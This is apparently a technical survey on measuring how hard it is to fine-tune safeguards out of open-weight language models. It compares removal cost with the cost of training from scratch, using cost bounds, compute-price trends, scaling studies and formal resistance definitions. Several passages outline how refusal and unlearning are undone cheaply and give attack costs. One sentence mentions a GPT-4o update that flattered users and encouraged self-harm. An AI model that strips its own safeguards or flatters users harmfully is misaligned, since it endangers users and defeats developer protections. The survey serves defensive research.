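# Computational hardness as a design criterion for safeguards in open-weight AI models

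## Why safeguards in public weights are judged by the cost of removing them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi are well-known families. "Open source" is a stricter term, which Lambert (2026) defines in *Open Language Models* as also requiring the developer to publish the training data and code.

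Developers usually try to keep open-weight models from giving certain kinds of help, such as advice on building a biological weapon. A safeguard is a property trained into the weights for that purpose. Once the weights are public, the people the safeguard is meant to stop can keep training the model until the safeguard is gone. No known safeguard survives unlimited retraining, so researchers grade safeguards by the cost of removing them. Under one proposed standard, a safeguard is strong enough if removing it costs an attacker at least as much as training an equally harmful model without the released weights.

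### Training and its price

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in that computation. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that has 501.3 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them to process each token.

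Training sets a model's weights, which start as random numbers. It runs a batch of text through the model, measures how wrong the predictions were and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each shift is called an update, or step. Pretraining repeats this process over a huge general corpus and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a comparatively small dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains that knowledge from pretraining carries over, so fine-tuning for a new task needs few examples and little effort. Fine-tuning for a harmful task needs just as little.

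Researchers count the cost of training in updates, tokens, arithmetic operations or money. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, give all four for a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each full run covered 550 billion tokens in about 131,000 updates. For the arithmetic, the usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens and $C$ the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions or multiplications. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to run the model and four to work out the corrections. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 instead of 6, mainly because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory, and arrived at $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. That took 128 Nvidia H100 chips about five days, or 15,632 chip-hours. A contract worth $476,000 paid for all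 the project's pretraining runs together.

Pretraining Beam took roughly a hundred times as much compute. By the same formula, its 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens give about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs. This excludes a later stage of reinforcement learning, which used some 10,500 chips for four weeks.

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. The largest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran against their own models used 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps, and took 17 hours on two chips. That is 8% of the number of steps in pretraining but only 1/1,800 of the tokens, because each pretraining step covered well over a hundred times as much text. A safeguard that "withstood 10,000 steps" may therefore have withstood only a small attack, and the number of steps can't show how much compute the attack took unless the size of each step is also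 known.

### Why safeguards come off

A company that hosts its own model can run programs that screen requests and answers. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without those programs, so only safeguards in the weights necessarily come with it. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose output filter users could remove by deleting a few lines of code.

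If a developer can fine-tune a model to refuse, anyone with the weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing, and this tends to take little training. O'Brien and colleagues cite a finding by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact underneath, so a little more fine-tuning revives them. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a safeguard by accident.

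Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that attackers have consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of fine-tuning updates, and that the best resistance outside testers have confirmed is several hundred. Developers of defences often report far more, which is a reason to discount results that nobody else has tried to break. Even if removing a safeguard took thousands of updates, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that defenders can only hope to make the work "sufficiently onerous".

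A developer also cannot correct a mistake after releasing the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it hosts itself, after outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A safeguard in public weights therefore has to hold against methods that nobody had thought of at release.

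### Refusal, unlearning and data filtering

How hard a safeguard is to remove depends a good deal on what the developer did to the model. Learned refusal changes a model's behaviour but not its knowledge. For Beam, Reflection had a model reason about requests with a written safety policy in view, discarded the bad answers, and trained on the rest without showing the policy. Together with reinforcement learning, this produced a model that refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's tests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. *BioTIER* (2026) tests this kind of safeguard for biology. It records whether a model answers, but does not score whether the answer would be useful. To remove learned refusal, an attacker only has to change the model's behaviour, since the model can already produce the answer.

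Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself after pretraining. The method in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model so that its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output, change on hazardous text but stay close to their original values on harmless text. Li and colleagues had hosted models in mind, where the provider can run unlearning after any fine-tuning by customers and just before deployment. With open weights, an attacker can modify the model after unlearning. It then matters a great deal whether unlearning has erased the knowledge or only blocked access to it, and the quick recoveries that Casper and colleagues describe suggest that it is often only blocked.

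The remaining approach is to leave harmful material out of the training data. Users can put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues objected, but they have to find suitable texts and teach the model a subject it never learned, rather than revive one it did. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues showed substantial resistance throughout the 305-million-token attack. Filtering seems to work better for bodies of knowledge than for behavior. Casper and colleagues find it promising for whole fields of science but weak against toxicity or a tendency to comply with harmful requests. Developers can combine the approaches. Reflection filtered personal data and sexual content out of Beam's training data, relied on later training for other harms, and plans filters for individual harms in future models.

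### WMDP-Bio, the usual yardstick

To measure how hard a safeguard is to remove, researchers must decide when the harmful ability has returned. For biology, most studies use WMDP-Bio, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark published by Li and colleagues. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing questions about how to make weapons would be dangerous, so the benchmark instead covers precursors to that knowledge, closely related topics and components of it.

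Li and colleagues infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but they don't infer the reverse, because a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. A low score for an open-weight model is less reassuring if a few dozen updates bring it back up, because it measured the model as downloaded and not what its owner could do with it.

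Guessing can also raise a model's score on the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They then gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 items. Their unfiltered model scored 73% on those items and 43% on the other 868. They therefore report results on the 868, and on a second version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. In a study that uses the full test, some of the apparently recovered ability may be skill at guessing from the answer options.

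Scores are also nearing the top of the scale. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78% and 86% for four open-weight models. It is unclear how much such scores matter outside the test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP correctly at a time when trials found that a range of models gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar gap in newer models, with large gains in information but low, uncertain gains in completing a biological project from start to finish. Researchers still use WMDP-Bio because it is public, scored automatically and comparable across papers. But a removal cost measured on it is the cost of restoring factual knowledge, which may be quite different from the cost of obtaining a model that would help an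 attacker in practice.

### How starting from scratch became the standard

Henderson and colleagues arrived at this criterion after considering policies such as export controls, restricted access and licences. They concluded that each becomes much less effective once weights circulate, as Llama's did when someone leaked them despite Meta's access rules. They therefore wanted a last line of defence in the model itself. They proposed preparing a model so that, for a harmful task, an adversary "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model", while the model stays useful for everything else.

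They separated two ways of making the attacker pay. One concerns data: given a fixed number of examples, the released model should learn the harmful task no better than a model with random weights. The other concerns computation, and here they fixed a level of performance $p$ and defined the saving that the released weights offer:

$$\mathcal{E}^{p}_{\text{compute}} = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta^{r}, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \tilde{\theta}, p)$$

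$C$ is the computation needed to reach $p$, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of training methods open to the attacker, $\theta^{r}$ is the random weights, and $\tilde{\theta}$ is the released weights. If $S$ is the computation needed from scratch and $A$ is the computation the attacker needs given the released weights, the attacker saves $S - A$. The defence succeeds when this saving is zero or negative. The removal ratio, $A/S$, should come close to 1. Henderson and colleagues tested only the data side, in a small experiment, and left computation to later work.

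In the equation, an attacker who starts from scratch trains a network with random weights directly on the harmful task. This is feasible for a small text classifier. A large language model with random weights, however, would learn little from a set of biology papers because it would not yet have learned language. The attacker would first have to pay for pretraining, which costs far more than training a small classifier.

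Deng and colleagues turned the preference into a design goal. They wanted fine-tuning a protected model for a restricted task to involve "a comparable or even greater overhead" than training from scratch, and they reported achieving this for classifiers and diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. They also noticed that an attacker who does worse by fine-tuning can always discard the weights and train from scratch. This means that $A$ can never exceed $S$ and the removal ratio can never exceed 1, so the "even greater" in the design goal adds no protection.

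In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker with a limited budget, who trains the model until it is harmful enough or the budget runs out. A defence can succeed simply by requiring more training than the budget allows. They assume that the attacker lacks the resources to train a large model from scratch, and leave anyone who can do so to compute governance, meaning controls on access to large amounts of computing power.

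The two approaches are compatible. A safeguard holds against an attacker with budget $B$ if $A$ is greater than $B$, and $A$ cannot exceed $S$. No safeguard in the weights can stop an attacker with a budget of $S$ or more, but raising $A$ to $S$ stops everyone else. The best argument for the from-scratch criterion is that meeting it provides all the protection that weights can offer, without anyone having to estimate attackers' budgets. The criterion can also be stricter than necessary. If a model would cost $10 million to train from scratch and the attackers worth worrying about have $10,000 each, a removal ratio of 0.01 would put the price of removal at $100,000 and stop all of them.

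Open-weight models are now capable enough for their safeguards to matter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months. It also notes that Washington debated a ban this year and decided against it, which leaves much of the decision to developers. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so that its public release would not advance the frontier of hacking ability. Reflection released Beam after judging that it adds no material risk beyond that of comparable open-weight models. Users can retrain the models that these judgements concern, yet in March, Casper and colleagues knew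 of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

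## The two costs being compared

The removal ratio, $A/S$, divides the attacker's cost by the from-scratch cost. The attacker's cost, $A$, is the minimum cost of getting a model with a stated level of harmful ability using the released weights. The from-scratch cost, $S$, is the minimum cost of getting one without them. The production cost, $P$, is the minimum cost of making the released, safeguarded model, and it limits how far apart $A$ and $S$ can be. All three have to be in the same unit, whether operations, chip-hours or dollars. $A$ and $S$ also have to refer to the same ability, because a model that passes a multiple-choice test may cost far less than one that can guide laboratory work.

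$A$ and $S$ are both minimum costs, which nobody can observe directly. The cost of a successful attack is an upper limit on $A$, while a failed attack shows only that one method doesn't work at that cost. What a developer spent on a training run is likewise only an upper limit on $S$, because a more efficient team might have spent less. A removal ratio computed from published figures therefore divides one probable overestimate by another, and may be too high or too low.

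### How the three costs limit one another

An attacker can always discard the weights and train from scratch, so $A \le S$. "Costs more to remove than to retrain" can therefore mean at most that $A = S$, in which case the weights give the attacker no help. When $A < S$, protection is a matter of degree. Deng and colleagues count an attacker as partly successful if fine-tuning the protected model gives a better result than training from scratch but a worse one than fine-tuning the original, unprotected model.

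The lower limit on $A$ takes one more step. Imagine someone who doesn't have the weights. That person can repeat the developer's work at cost $P$, which yields the safeguarded model, and then remove the safeguard at cost $A$. The result is a harmful model made without the released weights. Since $S$ is the least cost of getting one, it cannot exceed the cost of this particular route:

$$S \le P + A$$

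Together with the upper limit, this gives

$$S - P \le A \le S \qquad\text{and so}\qquad 1 - \frac{P}{S} \le \frac{A}{S} \le 1$$

The argument is simple cost accounting and applies to any safeguard on any kind of model, provided two conditions hold. First, $P$ must be what production would cost an outsider, including the cost of collecting any private data the developer used. Second, $A$ must be the typical cost for models that the procedure produces, because repeating a training run gives slightly different weights.

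Suppose a harmful model costs $10 million to produce from scratch, and a developer releases a safeguarded model that cost $1 million to produce. Removing the safeguard must then cost at least $9 million, whatever method the attacker uses. This minimum is high only because the released model cost so little compared with the harmful one. A spell-checker meets the criterion for bioweapons advice for the same reason. If the released model cost $9.9 million to produce, the guaranteed minimum falls to $100,000, and at $10 million it falls to zero.

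Useful general models are at that far end. Most of their training goes into language, general science and the ability to follow an argument, which harmless and harmful uses share. If a developer trains an ordinary capable model and then adds a safeguard, the model could already give the harmful help before the safeguard was added, so $S \le P$ and the lower limit on $A$ is zero. Filtering the training data changes this very little. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens, and the classifier that picked out hazardous documents added an estimated 0.83% to the computation. Skipping the filter is therefore one way to get the unwanted knowledge, with slightly less computation than the safeguarded model requires.

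For the models the criterion is meant for, the inequality allows $A$ to be anything from zero to $S$, so it doesn't rule out a ratio of 1. But a developer who wants that ratio must find a property of the weights that makes an enormous investment in shared knowledge useless for one purpose while leaving it available for all the others.

### A worked ratio

The approximation $C \approx 6ND$ gives a rough idea of where a real model stands. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues, the largest attack compares with pretraining as

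$$\frac{6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8})}{6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11})} \approx \frac{1.3 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOPs}}{2.3 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOPs}} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}800}$$

When the attacker and developer train networks of the same size, the 6 and the number of parameters cancel, so the ratio of their computation equals the ratio of the tokens they train on.

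The attack took 34 chip-hours and pretraining took 15,632 on similar chips, a ratio of 1 to 460. Relative to pretraining, the attack is four times as expensive in chip-hours as in tokens, probably because it used much smaller batches, which leave much of a chip idle. Since attackers pay for chip-hours, 1 to 460 is probably closer to the ratio in money.

Neither number is the removal ratio. The filtered models still resisted at the end of the attack, so 1 to 1,800 describes a budget they withstood. The true ratio must be higher for the attacks O'Brien and colleagues tried, but not necessarily for others. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the same models again in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Many different sets of weights compute the same outputs, and some learn faster than others. After a conversion that left its outputs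 unchanged, the filtered model reached 69.3% accuracy on the attack's training questions in 293 updates, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model, which was not converted. On questions held back from training, the filtered model still trailed, at 54% against 60%, and each figure is an average of only three runs. Even so, part of the measured resistance depended on which of the equivalent sets of weights the model used, and an attacker can change that. The conversion also adds to $A$, though here the amount was negligible.

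### What "from scratch" should mean

So far, $S$ has been the cost of an equally capable general model. This is reasonable if the harm depends on broad competence, such as reading the literature, planning experiments and working out why one failed. But it makes the criterion very demanding, because the attacker's cost has to match that of an entire pretraining run.

An attacker with a single purpose may not need all 550 billion tokens, since much of a general corpus is about sport, cookery and other subjects that contribute little to a weapon. The narrow baseline that Deng and colleagues used for small image models leaves out the general text a language model needs first, and nobody knows how much of that text it needs. If 1% of the tokens were enough, $S$ would fall by a factor of 100 and the worked ratio would rise from 1:1,800 to about 1:18, making the unchanged safeguard look 100 times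 better.

Distillation, in the loose sense now common, means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it can lower the baseline further. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examines how the developer DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Matching the results by ordinary pretraining would have taken several times more computation on a test of graduate-level science, and orders of magnitude more on a mathematics test. The essay's guess for broad ability is a several-fold saving. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, roughly 13 times the 305 million used in the attack.

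The figure of 4 billion tokens applies only to someone who can download another open-weight model, not to someone training from scratch, because the Qwen models had already been pretrained. The copies also performed worse than the original. On a hard mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter copy 72.6% and the 1.5-billion-parameter copy 28.9%. The attacker also needs a teacher that will answer harmful questions, and hosted models are designed to refuse them. The safeguarded model might serve as the teacher, but then the attacker is using the released weights and the computation counts toward $A$.

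The cheapest baseline is a rival model that has the harmful ability, has no working safeguard and is free to download. $S$ is then close to zero, and so is $A$, because $A$ cannot exceed $S$. The release gives the attacker nothing new, so in a sense the criterion is fully met, even by a model with no safeguard. Yet anyone can obtain the harmful ability. Open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones, as Epoch AI also finds, so an ability that only a hosted model has this spring may be downloadable by late summer, quite possibly behind a safeguard that costs a few dollars to remove.

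*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) shows how much depends on this choice. It studies how the provider of an open-weight image generator can help artists whose pictures carry an invisible protective pattern, by training the generator to spoil any edit of such a picture. The paper assumes that the attacker cannot get unprotected weights, and it does not consider training from scratch. Under those assumptions, the defence did fairly well. Ordinary protection failed within one pass through the attack data, while a version trained to resist survived 20, a gain the paper calls "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". But the experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public model, as a stand-in, and the paper points out that anyone who had the original components could put them back and undo the protection without any training.

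Taken literally, $S$ is the least cost without the released weights, so it covers every available route, including the use of rival models. This definition suits a developer deciding whether one more release would make the world more dangerous, but it is a poor way to judge a safeguard. The score improves whenever someone else makes a reckless release, and two developers with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other's model as the reason their own does no harm. To judge the safeguard itself, it is better to exclude rival models, as Kang and colleagues do, and fix the baseline as a model of stated breadth trained from random weights. A claim to have met the criterion means little unless it states the baseline.

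### Dollars and years

Whether an attacker can afford to remove a safeguard depends on the price in dollars, which a removal ratio doesn't give. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median price of H100- and H200-generation chips at $1.60 an hour in November 2026, and of the newest chips at $5.45. At those rates, the largest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, which took 34 chip-hours, would cost between $54 and $185, so $200 is a generous estimate. The 15,632 chip-hours of pretraining would cost about $25,000 at the lower rate. That figure leaves out staff, data and failed attempts, but it means that even a perfect safeguard on a model of this size would deter only attackers with less than about $25,000 to spend on computing.

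A safeguard can raise an attacker's costs further on a larger model, because larger models cost more to train from scratch. Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences instead of text, has 40 billion parameters and cost an estimated $10 million to train. At today's prices, a perfect safeguard on Evo 2 would put the harmful ability out of reach of nearly everyone.

Those prices fall, for two reasons. Chips do more work per dollar, and better methods and data reduce the amount of work needed to reach a given ability. If the two together divide the cost by a factor $g$ each year, a safeguard that is to stay above an attacker's budget $B$ for $t$ years must start at

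$$A_{\text{today}} \ge B \, g^{\,t}$$

Commonly used rates of improvement are 1.4 times a year for chips and 3 times a year for software, which multiply to 4.2 times a year, or a factor of 74 over three years. To keep the cost of removal above $10,000 for three years, perhaps long enough to put other defences in place, a developer would need a safeguard that costs somewhat over $700,000 to remove today. If only chips improve, the three-year factor is 2.7 and the safeguard would need to cost about $27,000 to remove today, which is still more than a hundred times the cost of the $200 attack.

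More recent estimates are less favourable to the defender. For chips, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November, gives growth in performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. According to Epoch AI, the rise was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For software, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a guess of about a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bases its figure on how the least computation needed to match an existing model's abilities has fallen over time. This is the relevant quantity for an attacker trying to reproduce a known model.

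The table applies these rates to the $10,000 barrier and to Evo 2's training cost.

| Yearly improvement | Combined factor | Removal cost needed today to stay above $10,000 for three years | Time for $10 million to fall to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips 1.4 | 1.4 | $27,000 | 21 years |
| Chips 1.49 | 1.49 | $33,000 | 17 years |
| Chips 1.49, software 2 | 3.0 | $265,000 | 6.3 years |
| Chips 1.4, software 3 | 4.2 | $740,000 | 4.8 years |
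| Chips 1.49, software 10 | 14.9 | $33 million | 2.6 years |
| Chips 1.49, software 50 | 74.5 | $4.1 billion | 1.6 years |

If software improves tenfold a year, a safeguard must cost $33 million to break at release to still cost $10,000 to break three years later. That is more than Evo 2 cost to train, so no safeguard on that model could meet the requirement. After two and a half years, an attacker could train an equivalent model for less than $10,000.

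There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the lower rows. The software estimates come from language models, and DNA models may not improve as fast. Epoch AI describes the evidence as shoddy and reports a criticism that one of the estimates could be up to nine times too high. Some of the gains also appear only in large training runs, so an attacker working on a small scale would miss part of them. In one comparison, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. On the other hand, some of the measured progress comes from distillation, where the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. That omission is a flaw when measuring scientific progress, but attackers don't have to train the teacher either, so they do need less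 compute.

The calculation is also firmer for $S$ than for $A$. These studies measure software progress as progress in training models to a given ability, which lowers $S$ directly. The estimates don't address whether fine-tuning away a safeguard gets cheaper at the same pace, but $A$ can never stay above a falling $S$. For a safeguard with a ratio near 1, $A$ will therefore fall at the same rate as $S$. With a ratio of 1 to 1,800, $A$ could in principle stay the same for years, though that cost is very low to begin with.

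Epoch AI's chip figures use purchase prices, but someone who needs 34 chip-hours will rent, and rental prices have risen lately. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that renting an H100 had become 40% more expensive as demand for AI services surged. In Sarı's index, which tracks a changing set of listings, the median for that generation of chips rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026. An attack that needs a fixed number of hours on those chips therefore costs a little more than it did two years ago. The shortage could last a while, but it would be a weak basis for a safety case.

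Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. Each new generation therefore starts with a higher from-scratch cost, and a safeguard on it could in principle be worth more. Once a model is released, however, the from-scratch cost of its abilities should only fall.

Even a barrier that works as designed may stop few of the people who could make a biological weapon. They also have to pay for a laboratory, materials and skilled work, and a group that can afford those is unlikely to give up over another $10,000. The barrier is most effective against people with little money, whom the other expenses may stop anyway.

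### Removal cost and model size

The $200 attack was on a fairly small model, so a lot depends on how removal cost grows with size. A benchmark for that growth follows from the formula for computation. Developers who want the most ability for their computation use roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with $N$ parameters then costs about $6N \times 20N$ to train, so $S$ grows with the square of $N$. If removing the safeguard takes $T$ tokens of fine-tuning, the attacker pays about $6NT$, and the removal ratio is

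$$\frac{A}{S} \approx \frac{6NT}{6N \times 20N} = \frac{T}{20N}$$

The ratio stays constant only if the number of tokens needed for removal doubles every time the model doubles in size. There is reason to expect that number to fall as models grow, because larger models learn more from each example and are better at inferring missing knowledge from related subjects.

Two studies from 2026 measured the growth, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text with the medical content removed. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For every safeguard tested, larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining computation, and that share fell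 fastest for unlearning applied after training. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover as the model trained on text with individual medical words and phrases removed.

In the same study, filtering out individual tokens produced a "7000× compute slowdown" in medicine for the largest models. The filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. This result is much more encouraging, but it measures how little medicine the model knew on release, and is easy to mistake for the computation needed to remove the safeguard. When filtered models were trained on medical papers, the trend with model size was unfavourable for how fast they could catch up.

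In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a safeguard with a better trend. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and interrupted pretraining at regular intervals with updates that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to match an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers. The shares are calculated assuming 20 pretraining tokens per parameter.

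| Parameters | Filtering alone: tokens to recover | Share of pretraining | Filtering plus suppression: tokens to recover | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 1 in 17,000 | 0.39 million | 1 in 5,800 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 1 in 37,000 | 0.47 million | 1 in 9,500 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1 in 87,000 | 1.58 million | 1 in 6,600 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 1 in 200,000 | 2.09 million | 1 in 9,900 |

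With filtering alone, the number of tokens needed for recovery fell slightly as the models grew ninefold, so the removal ratio dropped to about a twelfth of its starting value. With suppression, the number of tokens rose more than fivefold. Glarou and Jaggi emphasise that, at the largest size, recovery took 20 times as much compute with suppression as with filtering. But relative to the compute needed to train from scratch, recovery with suppression at best held steady, at between 1 in 5,800 and 1 in 9,900. The barrier was also tiny in absolute terms. Fine-tuning a billion-parameter model on two million tokens takes about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, or roughly half a minute on a single H100.

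These ratios are far below the 1 to 1,800 that the models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood, probably in large part because the studies tested for recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when its average error in predicting medical papers matched that of an unfiltered model, and a model may reduce that error partly by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with factual questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued their attack to eight times the recovery point, the largest suppressed model was still worse on medical exam questions than the one with filtering alone. So even for the same model and the same attack, removal can appear much easier or harder depending on how recovery is defined.

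The growth rates can be extrapolated, very speculatively, to larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the computation needed for removal grew 7-fold with filtering alone and 49-fold with suppression, while the computation needed for training grew 83-fold. This means they grew roughly as model size raised to the powers 0.9, 1.76 and 2, respectively. If removal costs $200 at 7 billion parameters, then at 700 billion it would cost about $13,000 with filtering alone and about $660,000 with suppression. Filtering alone would keep the cost above $10,000 for less than a year at almost any of the rates of decline above. Suppression would come close to meeting the three-year requirement if costs fall 4.2-fold a year, but would fall far short if they fall 15-fold.

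That projection combines a figure for removal compute from one experiment with growth rates from another, and extrapolates to models hundreds of times larger than any in the study. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, used a weaker suppression setting at the largest size, and caution that the trend may not extend to larger models or to hazardous knowledge. Their result does make it plausible that the compute needed to remove a safeguard can grow almost as fast as the compute needed for training. Removal compute would have to grow considerably faster to bring the removal ratio anywhere near 1.

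## Formal definitions of resistance proposed so far

Papers on tamper resistance make different choices about what counts as recovery, which attacks to allow and how to measure the effort an attack takes. *TamperBench* (2026), which ran nine attacks against 21 open-weight models, describes the result of these differences as "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". A formal definition would settle these choices before anyone runs an experiment.

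Researchers have proposed at least four formal definitions of resistance that bear on open-weight models. Two concern harmful fine-tuning, one concerns schemes that hide a model's original weights, and one concerns watermarks. All four specify what an attacker must achieve and under what limits, which helps define the attacker's cost, $A$, more precisely. None compares $A$ with the from-scratch cost, $S$.

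### Immunisation conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* treats an attack as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The attacker has a set of harmful prompts and answers, $D_{\text{harmful}}$, and adjusts the weights step by step to make those answers more likely, until the budget runs out. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness $f$, such as the score from a toxicity classifier, and the highest acceptable value, $\phi$. If $M^*_t$ is the immunised model after $t$ steps of the attack, strong resistance means that

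$$f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t$$

Weak resistance allows the attacker to succeed eventually. The defender tries to put off the first harmful step for as long as possible:

$$t_{\text{break}} = \min\{\,t : f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harmful}}) > \phi\,\}$$

The defence holds if $t_{\text{break}}$ is larger than the number of steps the attacker can afford.

No safeguard can have strong resistance against every kind of training, since an attacker can always train a model from scratch. The paper excludes that case by assuming the attacker lacks the resources to do so. But once the number of training steps is limited, strong resistance up to that limit is the same as weak resistance with a $t_{\text{break}}$ above it. Weak resistance is therefore the useful half of the definition, and $t_{\text{break}}$ is roughly $A$ measured in training steps.

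Resistance alone is easy to get, since a model that outputs nonsense is perfectly resistant. Three more conditions rule out defences of that sort:

- **Stability.** Before any attack, the immunised model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original: $g(M^*_0, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_0, D_{\text{ref}})$, where $g$ measures ability and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference dataset.
- **Generalisation.** The model resists harmful examples that the defender never had. The easier version draws them from the same domain, for instance new examples of toxic text. The harder version draws them from a different one.
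- **Trainability.** On a harmless dataset, the immunised model reaches the same performance as the original in nearly the same number of steps, so $|t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$.

Trainability is optional, because a model that cannot learn anything new is still safe. The paper still recommends it because many people with no bad intentions will want to undo a defence that also blocks harmless fine-tuning. If one of them publishes a method for doing so, it would work for attackers too.

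A small demonstration on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 shows how the conditions interact. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 5, and the original model's average of 1.22 served as $\phi$. After 75 steps of harmful fine-tuning on 300 examples, the immunised model still scored 1.22, but its answers had become strings of unconnected words, which a judge of harmfulness will rate as harmless. The immunised model passed the stability test because its predictions on ordinary text hadn't worsened, but immunisation also stopped it from learning a harmless task. The paper concludes that the experiment is too weak to establish either kind of resistance. A collapse like this stops the attacker only for that run, since they still have the downloaded weights and can try again with different settings.

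The main gap in the definition is that it doesn't specify how to choose the training settings. The paper recommends testing a wide range of them, including attacks designed with the defence in mind, but $t_{\text{break}}$ is defined for a single training run. The framework also omits reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights, and it counts training steps, which can be of any size.

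### Recovery time over a family of attacks

The definition that Rosati and colleagues gave in October 2026 deals with the choice of attack explicitly. An attack $\pi$ specifies which weights the attacker trains, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into updates), the step sizes and the way of sampling examples. Its recovery time is the first update at which the expected loss on the attack dataset falls to a threshold $\epsilon$:

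$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\pi) = \min\{\,t \ge 0 : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the released weights, $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ updates, and $L$ the average error on the attack dataset. If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite. For an attack family $\Pi$, what counts is the fastest member:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\Pi}(\theta) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\pi)$$

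A certificate is a lower bound on this number, calculated from some measurable property $\gamma(\theta)$ of the released weights:

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \tau^{\epsilon}_{\Pi}(\theta)$$

The bound has to hold for every release and every attack dataset in a stated class. A bound of one update is worthless, since any model that isn't already harmful needs at least one.

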